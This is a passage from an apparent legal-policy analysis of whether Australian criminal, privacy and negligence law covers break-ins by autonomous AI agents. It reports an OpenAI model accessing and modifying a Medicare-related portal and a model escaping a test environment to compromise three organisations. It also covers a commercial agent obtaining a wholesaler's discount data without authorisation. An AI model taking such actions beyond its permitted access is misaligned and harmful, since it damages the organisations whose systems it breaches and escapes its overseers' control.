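Breaking into computers is already a crime in all these countries, but the offences usually require a person's intent or knowledge, so they may not cover a break-in by an agent.

In Australia, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data, and section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note the law firm Sparke Helmore wrote before the Medicare case became public, explains that prosecutors must prove, among other things, that a person intended to cause the access or modification. That could be hard if the model acted on its own or outside its parameters. Evidence held in another country adds to the difficulty.

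The physical part of the offence looks fairly easy to prove in the Medicare case. The model read files that were not public. It also created a file, and under the Code, adding data counts as modifying it. But if Kwon is right that nobody directed the models to do this, no person at OpenAI intended it. The Code attributes the acts of employees, agents and officers to their company, but "agent" there means a person who acts for the company, and a court would have to read the word very broadly to include software.

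A prosecutor has one better argument, but it works only for break-ins that happen after the developer has learned what its model does. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a developer knows from experience that one run in 100 million ends in a break-in, and it then starts a billion more runs with the same model and the same internet access. It should expect about ten break-ins, even though it doesn't know which servers they will hit. The developer would answer that it had added safeguards since and that knowing of a risk is different from knowing that something will happen. If it had added them, it would have a good defence.

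A tester who mistakenly believes that a target is simulated doesn't know that access to it is unauthorised, even if they told the model to attack it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the systems of three organisations. Sparke Helmore notes that the evaluation was based on a mistaken belief about whether the model had internet access.

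ABC News reports that it isn't clear whether the portal breach broke any Australian law, though several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, came closer to conceding a gap when he said that the criminal law had to be up to date "for how this new technology is able to act". The "failure to prevent" offence that the government is considering would avoid the problem because liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps, rather than on what anyone intended.

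The start-up's case is harder still to prosecute because none of the three possible defendants had a guilty mind. The pharmacist asked for prices, the start-up sold a tool for running errands, and the model's developer published the weights months earlier and has never heard of the wholesaler. Prosecutors might have a case if the start-up had seen the agent do this before and kept selling it.

### Is general law enough?

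Until the Medicare case, Australia's official position was that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (Australian Government, April 2026). A respectable argument for this position is that general laws on security, privacy and negligence apply to both OpenAI and a five-person start-up, so no one has to measure training compute or decide which developers are at the frontier.

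A weak server is also vulnerable to any attacker, whether a person or an agent. In October the government had to take down several websites and patch them urgently after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Better defences would have protected those sites against both. PM&C agrees that the fundamentals of cyber security remain essential, and recommends that agencies replace old technology and put fewer systems on the internet. Someone who thinks general law is enough could also argue that one break-in with minor effects is a poor basis for a new regime, though the review predicts more incidents and cites comparable ones outside Australia.

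Most of these laws place their duties on the victim. In Australia, operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if its impact is significant, and within 72 hours if it is smaller but still relevant. The cyber security bill of 2024 also set a 72-hour deadline, but for businesses that pay a ransom, according to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. That deadline would not have applied to Services Australia, because nobody asked it for money. The bill also set up a board to review some incidents afterwards. Its reviews could produce useful lessons, but it can't examine a break-in that nobody has disclosed.

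Privacy law similarly requires organisations that hold personal information to take reasonable steps to protect it and to assess a suspected breach quickly. In the Medicare case, those duties would have fallen on Services Australia, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the model had reached any personal information. Privacy law would also do little to protect the wholesaler's discounts, because they are trade secrets, not personal information. Australia also lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy, but Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could get the evidence needed to show what an AI company did and that it was reckless.

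The firm recommends strong contracts as protection until legislation catches up. A contract helps a customer against a supplier whose agent misbehaves on the customer's network, but it doesn't protect a wholesaler whose website an unknown agent visits.

Negligence law seems the most suitable, because it doesn't require intent and can apply to any company. The wholesaler could argue that a careful start-up would have restricted and monitored the agent. It would have to show what care the start-up owed to a stranger, and there is no settled practice yet for supervising agents that a judge could compare the start-up's conduct with. It would also have to prove its loss. Courts are wary of claims for purely financial harm, and the harm from other shops learning about a discount is difficult to value. Services Australia's loss would mainly be its staff's time.

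South Korea has a similar problem. 김 reports that Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service thinks lawmakers need to work out how the AI Basic Act should connect with insurance and existing rules on damages when an agent causes harm. Insurance could cover a judgment that the start-up might have no money to pay. An insurer would also have a reason to ask what the agent can access before insuring it.

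A negligence claim can compensate a victim only if the victim knows whom to sue. Services Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI emailed it, and the wholesaler might never learn whose agent had visited. PM&C observes that AI developers can best see how their models behave. Yet none of these general laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia what the company already knew in August.
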